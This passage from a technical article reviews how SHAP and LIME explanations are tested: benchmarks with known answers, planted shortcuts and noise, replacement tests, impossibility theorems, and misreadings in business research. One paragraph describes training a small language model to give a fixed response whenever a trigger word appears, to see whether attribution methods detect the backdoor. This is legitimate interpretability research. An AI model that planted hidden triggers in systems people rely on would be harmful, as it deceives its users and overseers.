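| Interaction | AGOP-IxG | 0.534 | 0.521 | 0.402 |

Both tools do worse when the formula isn't linear, and LIME, which fits a straight line, worsens most. The comparison with AGOP-IxG needs more care because AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own alternative to these tools. It filters the slopes to keep patterns that are common across the training data, then multiplies each feature's slope by the feature's distance from its mean. On the two nonlinear tasks, the benchmark also defines a feature's "true" contribution as a slope multiplied by the feature's value, so its definition of importance is similar to AGOP-IxG's.

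SHAP defines a feature's contribution differently. For example, if the score is x₀x₁ + x₂ and the features are independent with mean 0, the benchmark's true contributions for a row with x₀ = 1, x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 1 are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The exact Shapley values are 0.75, 0.75 and 1, because Shapley's formula splits the product between its two features. The benchmark would therefore penalize SHAP for ranking x₂ first, even if the network had learned the formula perfectly.

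The top-k results on the sparse task also look worse than they are. Each score there depends on only two or three features, so the true top five must include some tied at zero. An explanation that found every feature that matters and filled the other places at random would average 0.50 or 0.65, depending on the class, which is not far from SHAP's 0.515.

Even the noise mass is ambiguous, because the networks may have used the noise columns. Random noise had changed some of the training labels, yet the networks got every training row right, so they must have memorised the rows with changed labels. If they used the noise columns to do it, SHAP was right to score those columns, and the filter in AGOP-IxG hides something the model does.

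Akhavan Rahnama (2023) argues in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that when the scores don't match the formula, either the explanation or the model may be at fault. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge, then trained a network that reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful explanation of that network would fail a test that expects the objects in both places to matter.

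### Models with known contributions

Setting a network's weights by hand removes doubt about what it computes. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks with hand-set weights, each with one kind of behaviour. An input's correct score was the effect of setting it to a reference value. The table gives the mean squared error against these scores, where 0 is a perfect match.

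| Behaviour | KernelSHAP | Permutation sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| Every input must be true | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

KernelSHAP and permutation sampling estimate the same Shapley values, so the gap between them comes from estimation, not from Shapley's formula. Tests like these can also expose software bugs. Lee and colleagues found that a widely used library applied one step of another explanation method, DeepLIFT, in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error from 62.9 to 0.

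Akhavan Rahnama prefers to train a readable model, such as a logistic regression, and read the correct contributions from its weights. Any mismatch is then an error in the explanation. But a tool that explains a logistic regression perfectly can still do badly on boosted trees.

### Planted shortcuts

A tester can also force a trained model to use a particular feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this with photographs of birds:

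1. Replace the labels with coin flips, so that nothing in the original photographs predicts them.
2. Alter every photograph that has a positive new label, for example by adding a watermark.
3. Train a network and check its accuracy on new photographs. If it is far above 50%, the network must be using the alteration.
4. Measure how much of the explanation's total score falls inside the altered region.

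For nearly perfect networks, that share should be close to 100%. SHAP did best of five methods, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have given 40%.

The labels can be only partly random. If the tester keeps each original label with a probability of 70% and flips it otherwise, the expected accuracy of a model that ignores the planted feature is at most 70%. The chance that such a model gets 400 or more of 500 test cases right is below one in a million.

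Lee and colleagues planted a shortcut in a small language model by training it to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Removing each word in turn assigned all of the score to the trigger, while permutation sampling assigned it 67%, LIME 37% and KernelSHAP 14%. In a version that responded to the trigger less reliably, no method assigned it more than 8%.

An explanation that passes this test can confirm a shortcut the tester already suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), participants who didn't know what to look for failed to detect the shortcuts with any of the methods tested. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports, in contrast, that explanations do contain a significant amount of information about unknown shortcuts. Both findings can be true, since a statistical comparison may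 pick up differences that people miss.

### Planted noise

A noise column seems like an even simpler test, because it shouldn't matter. In *Just add noise*, Li and Melikechi (2026) made such columns by shuffling the values in real ones, which keeps their spread but breaks their link with the outcome.

However, a model may use the noise. According to *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023), SHAP gave nonzero scores to random columns that a random forest had been trained on. Forests are especially likely to use continuous noise, because a column with many different values offers many places to split, and one of them will fit the training data by chance. In Li and Melikechi's simulations, forests regularly ranked 25 continuous features, 20 of them noise, above all 25 yes-or-no features. The rankings were based on how much the splits improved the fit, not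 on SHAP scores, but the result is a good reason to compare a noise column only with real columns of the same type.

The noise must be unrelated to the other features as well as to the outcome. Suppose one column records a sensor reading that includes some drift and another records only the drift. The second column is unrelated to the outcome, but the model can subtract it from the first to get a cleaner reading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such columns suppressor variables and lists SHAP and LIME among the methods that assign them importance. Shuffling the noise column's values avoids this problem by breaking any link to the other features.

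Adding noise features also requires retraining the model, and *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) found that they changed the SHAP ranking of the original features. A cleaner test is to add a column that the pipeline discards before predicting. SHAP with marginal filling must then give that column a value of 0, and LIME's coefficient for it should stay within LIME's noise floor.

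### Replacing the top-scored features

Planting features tests the tool on a modified model. To test the tool on the deployed model, a team can replace a case's top-scored features with other values and measure how much the prediction changes. Replacing low-scored features should change it less.

This test can reject a correct explanation. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy or a fraud flag, and an applicant has both. Replacing only one of them doesn't change the refusal, so the test counts each as irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues make this point about any model where either of two conditions is enough to produce the result.

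The replacement may also create an unrealistic row, as SHAP and LIME do, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Using less extreme replacement values only partly solves this. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that, for images, the replacements that removed the most information also pushed the inputs furthest from real data.

ROAR (remove and retrain) replaces the top features in every row and trains a new model on the altered rows, so the model is tested on the kind of data it was trained on. But the new model may rely on different features than the original did. When Katakam replaced SHAP's top 5 to 10% of columns in the Adult income data, accuracy rose slightly, from 81.5% to about 82%, presumably because other columns carried the same information. The final results for the five explanation methods differed by less than 2%, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

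The explanation's choice of columns to replace can reveal the answer. If "missed payments" is replaced mainly for people who default, a filled-in value in that column marks them as defaulters. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits a later method, ROAD, with demonstrating this leak and with using more careful filling instead of retraining.

Results like these mean little without a random ranking for comparison. In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026), random explanations scored 0.56 to 0.65 on a common faithfulness measure, compared with 0.62 to 0.86 for SHAP and 0.66 to 0.79 for LIME. On the dataset where SHAP scored 0.62, random explanations scored 0.56, and the margins of error overlapped.

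### Changing one feature directly

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and compared the change in the prediction with the feature's score. They tested 16 accurate models of California house prices and 27 of wine quality, on 50 cases each.

| Result | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
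|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature moved the prediction less than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between scores and changes | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Ratio of the top two scores didn't match the ratio of the changes | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Both tools did better than random scores, which had a rank correlation of about 0. But 26 to 33% of the features they rated as unimportant still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the test allowed.

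The test itself causes some of these failures. In the earlier linear model, an applicant who owes exactly the average of 20,000 correctly gets a SHAP score of 0 for debt, but owing another 10,000 would add 5 points. Shifting a feature by a fixed amount measures a slope, so it suits LIME without bins better than SHAP, and LIME did as well as SHAP or better in every row of the table. To test SHAP, a team should replace the feature with background values, because SHAP scores compare the applicant with those values. Even then, the sign of a score doesn't generally show what raising the feature would do, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves.

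### SHAP on features inside a language model

Researchers can also make direct changes inside a neural network, where the features are latent. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and one number may contribute to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as a much longer one in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original from it. Unlike the autoencoders in the first section, which compress their input, this kind expands it in the hope that each entry will represent a single concept. Researchers usually label an entry by reading the texts that activate it most, but this doesn't show that the language model uses the entry.

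In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP could find the features that matter. They passed sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, and used a sparse autoencoder to turn its state at one layer into 32,768 features. They then trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a review was positive. One was a logistic regression and the other a small neural network.

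Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP to explain the probes but made their interventions in GPT-2. They raised one feature at a time, ran the rest of GPT-2, and recorded how much more strongly it favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For 116 features, they compared these effects with each feature's SHAP score, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
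|---|---|---|
| SHAP, logistic probe | 0.256 | −0.054 (not significant) |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 (not significant) |
| Weights of the logistic probe | 0.096 (not significant) | 0.410 |

SHAP's correlations with size were weak, and when the study used random sets of 20 features instead of all 116, no result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. SHAP also agreed far better with two other attribution methods (0.42 and 0.62) than with the measured effects, so agreement between tools was poor evidence that they matched those effects.

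The SHAP scores may still describe the probes accurately. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use to predict the next word, and that feature should then get a high SHAP score.

The averaging probably explains much of the failure on direction. For the logistic probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its mean in the explained sentences and its mean in the background sentences. Both sets are random draws from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly luck, even though the weight's sign is fixed. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. They did better on direction in tests that switched off features active in the sentence, though the correlations were still only 0.14 and 0.09.

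Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so they would know what had changed. SHAP could often pick out the features that changed when they added a sentiment word (AUC 0.79), but it did little better than guessing when they deleted one (0.52). The "wonderful" and "awful" measure was itself imperfect, since it moved in the expected direction for only 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions.

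When a classifier is built on such features, changing the features it receives is the relevant way to test an explanation of it. Changes inside the language model are needed only to test claims about the language model.

### A test plan for one pipeline

Suppose a lender's pipeline takes 12 raw inputs, computes the debt-to-income ratio and other features, and predicts risk with boosted trees. KernelSHAP explains the whole pipeline's predictions in terms of the raw inputs, using all 4,096 coalitions and 40 background rows. Four tests check the software, the method and the deployed model.

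| Test | What to plant or change | Cases | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Replace the trees with the loan formula, 100 × ratio − 0.5 × income + 30 | The earlier applicant and background person | Any scores except +22.5 for debt, +12.5 for income and 0 for the other ten inputs |
| Planted rule | In a copy of the data, label a row 1 if its ratio is above the median and 0 otherwise, then retrain | 200 new rows | Neither debt nor income ranks first in more than 20 cases |
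| Size | In the deployed pipeline, replace the top feature with background values, then do the same for a random feature from the lowest six | 200 applicants | The top feature doesn't move the average prediction further in more than 20 cases |
| Direction | Use the top-feature replacements from the size test | The same 200 | The average prediction doesn't fall after replacing a positive score, or rise after replacing a negative one, in more than 20 cases |

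The planted rule uses the debt-to-income ratio because the team needs to know whether the explanation attributes a constructed feature's effect to the right raw inputs. The test is valid only if the retrained model is accurate, say on 95% of new rows. The team should also train a model without debt and income. If that model is nearly as accurate, other inputs can substitute for them, and an explanation that ranks those other inputs first may be correct.

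The limit of 20 failures in 200 cases is a choice. Under it, an explanation method that is right 95% of the time will almost always pass, and one that is right 85% of the time has about a 3% chance of passing. With 50 cases and a limit of 5, the weaker method's chance of passing would rise to 22%. SHAP would meet the 10% limit on house prices, where its failure rate was 6%, but not on wine quality, where it was 26%.

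The team should also run the size test on random rankings. These should fail in about half the cases, and if they fail much less often, the test has a mistake. The team should then repeat the size and direction tests with replacement values from applicants who resemble the case on the other inputs. If the results change, the first ones may have come from unrealistic rows, and the team should treat the question as unresolved.

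If the explanation gets a known answer wrong, the problem is probably in the wrapper or the settings, and the team has to fix it before running anything else. If only the size or direction test fails, joint effects are a likely cause, as with the bankruptcy and the fraud flag. Replacing pairs of features in the failed cases will show whether joint effects are the cause. If they aren't, the lender shouldn't use the scores to give applicants reasons for a refusal.

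## What additive scores for one prediction cannot show

A SHAP explanation of a model with 12 inputs consists of 12 scores and a reference value. Very different models can produce the same 13 numbers, even if the explanation passes every test in the previous section. So a reader who has only the scores may not be able to work out what the model would predict if an input changed.

### Two models with the same scores

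Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common in the background data. One possible model is XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Another is the weighted sum

h = 0.5 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) − 0.5(x₂ − 0.5)

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
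| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both models output 1 for the case (1, 0), and both average 0.5. In h, each input adds 0.25 whether it comes first or second, so each gets a SHAP value of 0.25. In XOR, knowing one input leaves the average at 0.5, so the input that comes first adds nothing and the other adds 0.5. Averaging over the two orders again gives each input 0.25. But flipping both inputs leaves XOR at 1 and changes h from 1 to 0.

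The same thing can happen with an ordinary lending rule. The lender from the previous section refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy or a fraud flag, while a second lender refuses only people with both. In this example, the applicant has both and the single background person has neither.

| Kept at the applicant's value | Refused for either | Refused only for both |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
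| bankruptcy | 1 | 0 |
| fraud flag | 1 | 0 |
| bankruptcy and fraud flag | 1 | 1 |

SHAP gives the bankruptcy and the fraud flag 0.5 each under both rules. If the fraud flag is a mistake, correcting it reverses the second lender's refusal but not the first's. The applicant can't tell from the scores which rule the lender uses.

### Interaction indices

An interaction index measures how much two features add together beyond what they add separately. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the Shapley version, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999. For features i and j among n features, it is

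φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains neither feature. With only two features, this reduces to v(both) − v(i alone) − v(j alone) + v(neither). The result is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 for XOR and 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0 for h. For the lenders, it is −1 if either mark is enough and +1 if refusal takes both. A negative index means that the features are partly redundant, and a positive one means that they reinforce each other.

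With two features, each SHAP value is the feature's effect on its own plus half the interaction. In the loan pipeline with the risk formula 100 × ratio − 0.5 × income + 30, debt alone added 20 points and income alone added 10. Their interaction was 60 − 45 − 35 + 25 = 5, so the SHAP values were 22.5 for debt and 12.5 for income.

The number of indices grows quickly with the number of features. Twelve features form 66 pairs, while 40 form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Calculating the second bracket directly takes four outputs for a pair and, as *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) notes, 2^k for a group of k features. But a team that has already run all 4,096 coalitions of 12 inputs can calculate every interaction from the saved outputs.

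Larger models require sampling, which is less accurate for interactions than for single scores. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the variance of one common estimator. With a fixed number of sampled coalitions, the bound grows with log n for single features, n for pairs and n² for triples, where n is the number of features.

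ProxySHAP, a method from Thies and colleagues, trains boosted trees to predict the model's output from a list of which features are present, then calculates the interactions in those trees exactly. It can correct for the difference between the trees and the model, but Thies and colleagues recommend this correction mainly for fewer than 30 features because, with more features, it can add more noise than it removes. ProxySHAP had lower errors than earlier estimators across 54 datasets.

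If the model consists of trees, a team can calculate its interactions exactly without a proxy. Two features can interact in a tree only if they appear together on some path from the root to a leaf. This shortcut applies to interactions between the input columns of the final model g. The team still needs a general estimator for a wrapped pipeline f, because T can create interactions that g doesn't have. For example, if T computes the XOR of two inputs and g outputs that column, g has no interactions, but f has an interaction of 0.5.

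Pairwise indices can also hide joint effects of three or more inputs. For example, a model might output 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. With uniform background data, the average output is still 0.5 when any two inputs are known. But when the output is 1, each of the three pairs gets an index of 0.25, because the formula spreads the three-way effect over the pairs.

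### Guessing a model's behaviour from its scores

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a SHAP score may give no reliable information about how a model responds to changes in a feature. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- It is complete if the scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data.
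- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference point to the case. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem also requires that, for any possible model and any two-piece linear function, the class of possible models includes one that matches the first model near the case and follows the function further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Boosted trees' predictions change in steps, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, although many small steps can approximate a slope. Some background rows must also lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

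Suppose an applicant owes 20,000, the two background people owe 10,000 and 40,000, and debt is the only input that matters. These are the risks that two models predict:

| Debt | 10,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 27% | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| Model B | 40% | 33% | 30% | 25% | 10% |

Both models' predictions average 25% over the background people, so debt scores +5 in each. Repaying 3,000 would lower the applicant's risk to 27% in model A and raise it to 33% in model B. The proof generalises this example by adjusting a model's behaviour further from the case to produce the average that a given score requires. A rich class of models therefore contains one that combines any behaviour near the case with any score.

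Bilodeau and colleagues consider two practical tasks. The first is recourse, which means finding out whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the prediction. The second is checking for spurious features, which means testing whether the prediction responds at all to a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray.

In the theorem, each task is a choice between two hypotheses, such as "risk rises with debt here" and "risk falls with debt here". Any rule for choosing between them has two worst-case chances of being right, one for models where the first hypothesis is true and one for models where the second is. If the rule uses only the scores, these chances can't sum to more than 1. A coin flip already reaches that limit with 0.5 and 0.5, as does always giving the same answer, with 1 and 0. Scores are "no better than random guessing" in this worst-case sense, which doesn't mean that people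 who use SHAP are wrong half the time in practice.

They also proved a result for a very simple class of models, a × xⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. Under certain conditions on the background data, the score and the slope at x = 1 have different signs in 25% to 50% of these models.

The experiments used neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test, while LIME and plain slopes did much better on some tabular tasks. But the recourse test put SHAP at a disadvantage, because the direction was inferred from whether the score exceeded a threshold. That rule can fail even in a linear model, where the slope can be worked out from the SHAP score and the average together.

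Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model to answer it. The lender can find out whether repaying 3,000 would help by running the pipeline once more with a debt of 17,000. By comparison, one of the KernelSHAP explanations described earlier took up to 60,000 evaluations.

Checking whether a feature matters anywhere in a range takes more queries, because the output could change between the values tried. If the output can't change by more than L per unit of the feature, a bump of height ε must be about 2ε/L wide. A random query in a range of width δ then has roughly a 2ε/(Lδ) chance of hitting it. For a bump of 1 percentage point, a range of 10,000 and a maximum slope of 1 point per 1,000, that chance is 20%, so 20 random queries all miss the bump about 1% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features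 that can change together. In one example, testing ten features jointly took about 20,000 evaluations for a detection rate above 90%.

The theorem still applies when the final model is simple but T is complex. Suppose g is linear and the applicant knows only that T is a neural network. The scores then show how g responds to the latent features, but the applicant's question about debt concerns f, which can be as flexible as T. Querying the whole pipeline answers that question, however complex T is.

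### Whether an explanation narrows down the model

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts from what the recipient of an explanation already knows. Suppose an applicant knows that the model belongs to some class and that it predicts a risk of 30% for a debt of 20,000. If the class contains only straight lines, infinitely many of them pass through that point, but only model B also gives debt a score of +5 with the same background people. Models A and B and infinitely many others match both the prediction and the score if the class contains every possible curve.

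They call an explanation informative if the models that fit both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex set than those that fit the prediction alone. Their measure is Rademacher complexity. Draw n random cases, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin flip, and see how well the best-matching function in the set F follows the labels:

Rₙ(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

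A set of models is complex if it can fit almost any pattern of labels. An explanation isn't informative just because it rules out a few models. One that only repeats the prediction isn't informative either, although it is perfectly faithful.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP with marginal filling is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, assuming continuous features. The scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for rows that share at least one exact value with the case being explained. Randomly drawn cases almost never share one. A deep enough tree can fit all of them in tiny leaves and still have the required scores, so the scores don't restrict its predictions for those cases.

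A tree of limited depth doesn't have that freedom. A tree of depth 3, for example, has at most eight leaves. If it needs all of them to fit the labelled cases, it can adjust its average only a little, so knowing the average narrows down which labels it can match. SHAP is therefore informative for shallow trees, given enough random cases.

This standard is easy to meet. The proof for shallow trees uses only the sum of the scores, which, together with the applicant's own prediction, gives the average prediction. Telling the applicant that the average risk is 22%, without any feature scores, would be informative in the same sense. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation carries. Real boosted trees also fall between the two results, since an ensemble of 200 trees with a depth of 6 is limited but can have 12,800 leaves.

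SHAP and similar methods explain one decision using the model's outputs on other inputs. The explanation should therefore arguably restrict what those outputs can be, even if its purpose is to describe that decision rather than help someone reconstruct the model. An uninformative score can still be a true statement about averages, but it doesn't help the applicant predict what the model does with other cases.

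They propose two remedies:

- The developer can disclose that the model is simple, for example by stating the maximum depth of a tree. For a pipeline, this has to describe f. "We use logistic regression" is little help to an applicant if an autoencoder produces the features.
- The developer can certify that the explanation holds in a neighbourhood. For a chosen radius r and constant δ, this means that the explanations of any two cases within r of the applicant differ by at most δ times the distance between the cases. If T puts age into bins, the scores can jump at a bin edge, so the certified neighbourhood may have to stop there.

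They prove that the neighbourhood certificate makes an explanation informative only when the explanation is the model's slope, which excludes SHAP. They also show that a rule such as "everyone with a debt above 20,000 and an income below 45,000 is refused" is informative even for unlimited trees, provided that it covers a share of the population and has no exceptions, since any exception removes the guarantee. They find it hard to imagine that current methods would be appropriate under the EU's AI Act without such additions.

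### Scores for logically irrelevant features

Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues have criticised SHAP since 2023 with small models whose exact scores they consider misleading. Sampling error and software faults play no part in these examples. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, use a tree with two yes-or-no features. Rescaled and turned into a lending example, it predicts these risks:

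| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 20% | 60% |
| Self-employed | 50% | 50% |

The applicant, who is self-employed and has missed a payment, has a 50% risk. If all four groups are equally common, the average risk is 45% overall, 50% among self-employed people and 55% among people with a missed payment. Self-employment raises the risk by 5 points if it is considered first and lowers it by 5 if it is considered second, so its SHAP value is 0. The missed payment raises the risk by 10 points if it is considered first and by 0 if second, so its SHAP value is +5. But without the missed payment, this applicant's risk would still be 50%.

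Their definition of relevance comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such explanation. Here self-employment guarantees 50% on its own, so it is relevant and the missed payment isn't, yet SHAP gives the missed payment the larger score.

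For numerical predictions, the definition also needs a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. The paper sets this at 0.5 on its scale, which is 10 points here. Read literally, this tolerance makes the missed payment relevant too, since holding it fixed guarantees a risk of 50% or 60%. The example works with any smaller tolerance, but relevance depends on this choice.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) prove in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that similar cases exist among yes-or-no classifiers with arbitrarily many features and among smooth models with continuous outputs. The proofs do not establish how often training produces such models.

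A more serious objection is that SHAP answers a different question. Learning about the missed payment before learning that the applicant is self-employed raises the expected risk from 45% to 55%. SHAP counts that rise, which is a real property of the model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper in this line of criticism, describes abductive explanations as answers to "Why?" and Shapley values as measures of contribution. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) links the two with the premise that scores which capture importance should be closely connected to the features in logical explanations. People who reject this premise can accept the examples and keep using SHAP.

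But the critics have a point about how people use the scores. A lender that reports the missed payment as the main reason for this applicant's risk misleads the applicant, even if every SHAP value is correct.

The revised scores keep Shapley's formula but set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, self-employment scores 1 and the missed payment scores 0. A feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

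Unlike SHAP values, however, these scores don't measure the size of a feature's effect. Suppose a linear model has 12 continuous features, all with nonzero weights, and no tolerance is allowed. Only the full set of 12 guarantees the exact prediction, so every feature scores 1/12, whether its weight is 100 or 0.01. A tolerance would let the weakest features drop out, but the scores still wouldn't measure effects in percentage points.

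They are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features has this difficulty.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes nuSHAP, a tool that is fast enough to use because it checks the guarantee only on a sample of rows. The guarantee then covers only those rows. If the sample is the training table and no one else in it has the applicant's exact income, income alone will appear to guarantee the prediction.

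Researchers compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings. Average scores ranged from 0.0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about irises, and the score for census data was 0.37. The researchers conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, which is too strong for the datasets with the highest scores. Low agreement doesn't show which ranking is more useful, since the two tools measure different things.

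For a pipeline, the definition again depends on which features it covers. If g receives debt, income and their ratio as separate columns, checking every combination of values includes impossible ones, where the ratio contradicts the debt and income. A feature could be relevant to g only because of these impossible combinations. Applying the definition to the raw inputs of f avoids this, but a complex T makes the guarantee harder to check.

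### Where the scores do determine the model

In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. Anyone who knows the model is linear can therefore calculate the weight, unless the feature's value is exactly average. For model B above, the score was +5 and the applicant's debt was 5,000 below average, so the weight is −1 point per 1,000. LIME also recovers linear models, though its default binning can obscure the weight.

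The guarantee also covers additive models, which are sums of curves, one per feature. A feature's score is then the height of its curve at the case's value minus the curve's average height. Plotting many applicants' scores for debt against their debts traces the debt curve, which shows how a change in debt would change the prediction for any applicant.

A single explanation gives only one point on each curve. Günther and colleagues prove that such an explanation isn't informative if the curves can be trees of unlimited depth, even though every score is exactly right. The applicant would need the rest of each curve, or a guarantee that the curves are simple.

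When g is linear or additive, these guarantees can extend to the raw inputs, depending on T:

- If T changes each column separately, for example by taking logarithms or sorting values into bins, f is additive.
- If T takes weighted sums, as principal component analysis does, and g is linear, f is linear.
- If T divides one column by another or passes them through a nonlinear autoencoder, f generally isn't additive, however simple g is.

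A small change to a feature can sometimes restore the guarantee. The logarithm of the debt-to-income ratio equals the logarithm of debt minus the logarithm of income, so a linear model that uses this logarithm instead of the plain ratio is additive in debt and income. If the model is a logistic regression, its log-odds are additive but its probabilities are not.

Many trained models are neither additive nor similar to the worst cases in the proofs. Models aren't trained to defeat explanations, and the tests by Spieker and colleagues suggest that the scores are often informative. The theorems don't show that failures are common. Some defenders instead cite SHAP's popularity and the discoveries made with it, but Létoffé and colleagues are right that popularity doesn't establish rigour.

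A team can measure how close its pipeline is to the favourable case by fitting an additive model, which Günther and colleagues mention as a proposed way to judge SHAP explanations. The team would fit this model to the pipeline's predictions, not the real outcomes, and check it on new rows. The best additive fit to XOR on uniform data is a constant 0.5, which explains none of the variation, while the fit to h explains all of it. If an additive model explains 98% of the variation in a lender's predictions, the scores usually leave out little about joint effects among ordinary applicants. If it explains only 70%, the explanation should include the largest interactions, and the lender should run the pipeline on any specific change an applicant asks about.

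## How people read the scores

A loan officer who sees "debt-to-income ratio: +8" could take it to mean any of three things:

- The model predicted a higher risk for this applicant because of the ratio.
- Borrowers with high ratios default more often.
- Lowering the ratio would make this applicant less likely to default.

A correct SHAP value supports only the statement about the model. The other two are about borrowers, and SHAP uses the model's outputs, not records of who defaulted.

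### One correct score and three claims

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers and constructs a yes-or-no feature, "debt is more than 40% of income".

| | Ratio above 40% | Ratio of 40% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Lost their job | 150 of 300 defaulted (50%) | 50 of 100 defaulted (50%) |
| Kept their job | 20 of 200 defaulted (10%) | 40 of 400 defaulted (10%) |
| Everyone | 170 of 500 defaulted (34%) | 90 of 500 defaulted (18%) |

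The model's input data doesn't include job losses. The model uses only the ratio feature, and predicts a risk of 34% for a high ratio and 18% for a low one. With all 1,000 borrowers as background data, the average prediction is 26%, so a high ratio gets a SHAP value of +8 percentage points. This is exactly how much the ratio raised the model's prediction above the average.

The claim about the data is also true here, but we know that only from the default counts. If 26% of next year's borrowers in each group defaulted, the ratio would no longer predict default, but SHAP would still give +8 for the same model and background data.

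The causal claim is false if, as the table suggests, job loss explains the whole difference. An applicant who repaid enough debt to get below 40% would lower their predicted risk from 34% to 18% and might get the loan, but their real chance of defaulting would stay the same.

It is also unclear what it means to change a constructed feature. Halving someone's debt or doubling their income changes their debt-to-income ratio by the same amount, but the two may have very different effects on whether they can repay.

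Padmanabhan and colleagues similarly warn that in medicine, a high SHAP value may reflect an unmeasured factor that the feature stands in for. Readers could also easily mistake the units in one of their examples. A patient's SHAP scores sum to −0.19, which they describe as a risk about 36% lower than average. Both numbers are right, because 19 percentage points is about 36% of an average risk of 53%.

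### What business researchers claim from SHAP and LIME

Published research often treats the scores as evidence about the data. Wang and colleagues searched for business papers published since 2017, along with working papers, and stopped when they had 150 that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. A separate search of leading journals found 56. Removing duplicates left 181 papers. The researchers and a language model each labelled every paper, and the researchers re-examined those where the labels differed.

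Of the papers reviewed, 42.5% made claims about the data. A typical claim is that a positive SHAP value means a variable promotes the outcome, when it only means that the variable raised the prediction. Papers that explicitly limited their conclusions to the model did not count toward the 42.5%. The rate was 16.1% in the leading journals, which implies about 54% in the other papers. The sample wasn't random, so these rates may not hold for business research as a whole.

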